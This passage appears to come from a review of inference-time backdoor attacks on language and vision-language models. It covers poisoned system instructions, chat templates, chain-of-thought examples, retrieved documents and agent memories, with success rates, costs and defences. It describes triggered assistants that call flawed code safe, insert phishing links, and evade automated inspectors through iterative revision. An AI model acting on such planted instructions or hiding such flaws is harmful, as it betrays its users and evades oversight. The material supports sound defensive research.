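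With a patterned frame around the image, the attack succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 in 72.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and settings. When the reply had to be a precise command for another program, the attack succeeded 46.5 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues computed the patterns with full access to the models, and they describe the camera attack as mainly a concept.

The AnyDoor paper also says that the attack preserves accuracy on questions without the trigger, but its measurements show that the answers change considerably. It compares answers with and without the frame using ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording and gives identical texts a score of 100. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 58.5 and 77.4. An answer can be worded differently and still be right, so this doesn't directly measure lost accuracy. But two other models that give very short answers kept exactly the same answer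 in only 60.5 and 73.0 percent of cases.

These tests also left the model's weights unchanged. But zero accuracy loss is guaranteed only on inputs the attacker doesn't alter, and here the pattern is in every image, so the attack may reduce accuracy. The same is true of attacks that leave text in a language model's input.

### Instructions hidden in an assistant

A language model answers a user's question $q$ on the basis of everything in its input:

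$$y = F_\theta(s, e, d, m, q)$$

Here $s$ is the operator's instructions, $e$ is a set of worked examples, $d$ is documents the system has looked up, and $m$ is notes saved from earlier conversations. An attacker who can write any of these four can make the answer depend on a trigger in $q$, until someone removes the attacker's text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, also lists in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its input, among the places backdoors can occur.

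Several companies let customers turn a general model into a specialised assistant by writing instructions for it, and then share the assistant with others. Users usually can't see the instructions. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) introduced backdoors written into these instructions and triggered by a word, a sentence structure or a topic.

In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the attack on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. A second language model writes the malicious instructions and revises them after each test. Averaged over the four models, the assistant called flawed code safe in 92.7 percent of triggered cases and put a phishing link in its comments in 94.5 percent. The attack made the assistant write insecure code in 88.7 percent of cases for one type of flaw and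 57.5 percent for another. With harmless instructions, the trigger alone produced the attacker's result in at most 7.5 percent of cases, so the malicious instructions caused most of the effect.

Without the trigger, the backdoored instructions performed better than the harmless ones on three of the four tests. For example, their accuracy at finding flaws was 57.6 percent, compared with 46.3 percent for the harmless instructions. The backdoored instructions were tuned for good ordinary performance while the harmless ones were generic, so the difference doesn't mean that the backdoor helps. A fair comparison would tune both.

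In most settings the backdoor never activated without its trigger, but in the worst case it activated on 25.9 percent of inputs that lacked the trigger. That is probably 7 of only 27 test samples, so the true rate is uncertain. In programming languages other than Python, the success rate for hiding flaws ranged from 4.8 to 84.2 percent, depending on the model and the language.

Creating one of these backdoors took at most 94 minutes and cost between $0.41 and $23.21 in model usage fees. The attacker needs no weights, training data or GPUs, but must persuade people to use the assistant.

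Someone who distributes a model for download can also hide instructions in the files that come with it. *BadTemplate* (2026) puts them in the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a supplier hides instructions in a model's configuration and a company uses the model to answer email. An outsider can then activate the backdoor by sending a message in a particular writing style. With a Biblical style as the trigger, this worked 90.0 percent of the time on GPT-4, a much older model than those Chen and colleagues tested.

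### Worked examples

People often include a few solved problems in a prompt to show the model how to reason. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) altered some of these examples. Each altered question contained a trigger, and its solution included an extra step that changed the final answer, such as multiplying it by 2.1. The model followed these examples and added the same step whenever a new question contained the trigger. The attack succeeded at most 18.3 percent of the time when the examples had changed answers but no extra step.

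BadChain met the same two conditions, no access to training data and none to parameters, that Cerreta and Costa later claimed to be the first to meet. These are its results on two sets of mathematics problems, with a short string of symbols as the trigger:

| Model | GSM8K (school problems), attack success | GSM8K, accuracy without trigger | MATH (competition problems), attack success | MATH, accuracy without trigger |
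|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 91.2 → 90.9% | 82.4% | 71.5 → 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.2% | 72.2 → 69.0% | 57.8% | 59.6 → 42.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 89.1% | 59.3 → 58.8% | 84.8% | 29.8 → 29.3% |
| Llama 2 | 65.7% | 49.6 → 45.8% | 82.4% | 33.6 → 19.3% |

Xiang and colleagues describe the accuracy loss as negligible in most cases, which is fair for GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but GPT-3.5 lost 17 points on the competition problems and Llama 2 lost 14. These losses are larger than almost any from poisoned training in the experiments described earlier, even though the weights never changed. The altered examples were in every prompt, and they made the two models worse even at questions without a trigger.

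The success rates count every case where the model added the extra step. The model also had to solve the problem correctly to give the exact answer the attacker wanted. GPT-4 did both on only 47.1 percent of the competition problems, and Llama 2 on 5 percent. This requirement is one reason the attack works better on more capable models.

The attack could also be fragile. In the altered examples, the trigger came at the end of the question. When the researchers moved it to the middle of a new school problem, GPT-4 added the extra step only 6 percent of the time. On true-or-false questions, the trigger's position made no difference.

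### Retrieved documents and stored memories

Many systems search a collection of documents, or the web, and put the results in the model's input. An attacker who can add a document to that collection can get text into the input without access to the prompt. New pages can change a frozen model's answers on the day they appear, without changing its weights.

The attack has to succeed twice, because the search must find the document and the model must then act on it:

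$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[\text{found}] \times \Pr[\text{acted on} \mid \text{found}]$$

Unlike a malicious example included in every prompt, the document affects a query only if the search returns it. If the search returns it for 90 percent of triggered queries and the model acts on it in 80 percent of those cases, the attack succeeds on 72 percent of triggered queries. If the search also returns it for 0.1 percent of ordinary queries, it can change at most 0.1 percent of ordinary answers.

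Two attacks from 2024 showed that a fixed model can be attacked this way. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes documents for particular questions, each of which resembles its question and supports a false answer. In AgentPoison, the attacker plants entries in an AI agent's memory or document collection and chooses a trigger that makes the search return those entries whenever a query contains it.

A stored memory lasts longer than a prompt because the system can retrieve it in later conversations until someone deletes it. If the owner installs a new version of the model but keeps the old memories, the new version will read the same malicious entry, though it may respond differently.

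### Protecting the input

Blurring, cropping or compressing an image can disturb a computed pattern, but the results vary. Random noise lowered AnyDoor's success rate from 95.5 to 45.5 percent on computer-generated images, but only from 89.5 to 74.0 percent on ordinary photographs, and cropping and resizing made almost no difference. The patterns from Cerreta and Costa are broad changes in colour and brightness. Small shifts, blurring, compression or brightness changes lowered their accuracy by at most 2.1 points. The researchers suggest watching for large numbers of similar queries, which might expose the search, but they didn't test this, and it wouldn't help if the attacker could download the model.

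Training on altered images gives partial protection. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned one network on images with universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation against the fine-tuned network. The new perturbation changed 76.2 percent of labels, down from 93.7 percent before fine-tuning.

For documents and memories, the operator can record where each item came from and let the model read only trusted sources, which keeps out pages by unknown authors. After an attack, the records also let the operator delete everything from the same source. These measures give less protection when a trusted source accepts public edits, as Wikipedia does, or when the attacker is an employee.

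Another defence is to separate instructions from data. The system marks outside text as data, and the model is trained not to follow commands in it. But the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so the separation depends on how well it learned the rule. The rule also doesn't stop the model from relying on a false statement in a document, and it fails completely if the attacker wrote the trusted instructions, as in a malicious assistant. A firmer safeguard is to require a person's approval before the system sends data or runs commands after reading untrusted text.

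Filters can look for suspicious instructions before anyone uses them. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to inspect instructions from earlier attacks. It flagged the simplest ones every time and BadChain's in four out of five attempts, with no false alarms on harmless instructions. Automated inspection missed the instructions from Chen and colleagues' own attack 60 to 100 percent of the time, partly because the attack had tested its text against an automated inspector and revised it until it passed. Three further defences on GPT-5.4 missed 40 to 80 percent of them. One of the three looks for words that don't fit their context, which doesn't help when the trigger is ordinary program code.

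Altering the prompt can also stop the trigger from changing the answer, but it makes the model less accurate when there is no attack. Xiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the reasoning steps in each example. On the school problems, this reduced BadChain's success rate on GPT-4 from 97.0 to 37.7 percent, but it also reduced accuracy with clean examples from 91.2 to 83.6 percent. Shuffling all the words in the steps reduced the attack's success rate to 0.4 percent and accuracy with clean examples to 53.5 percent.
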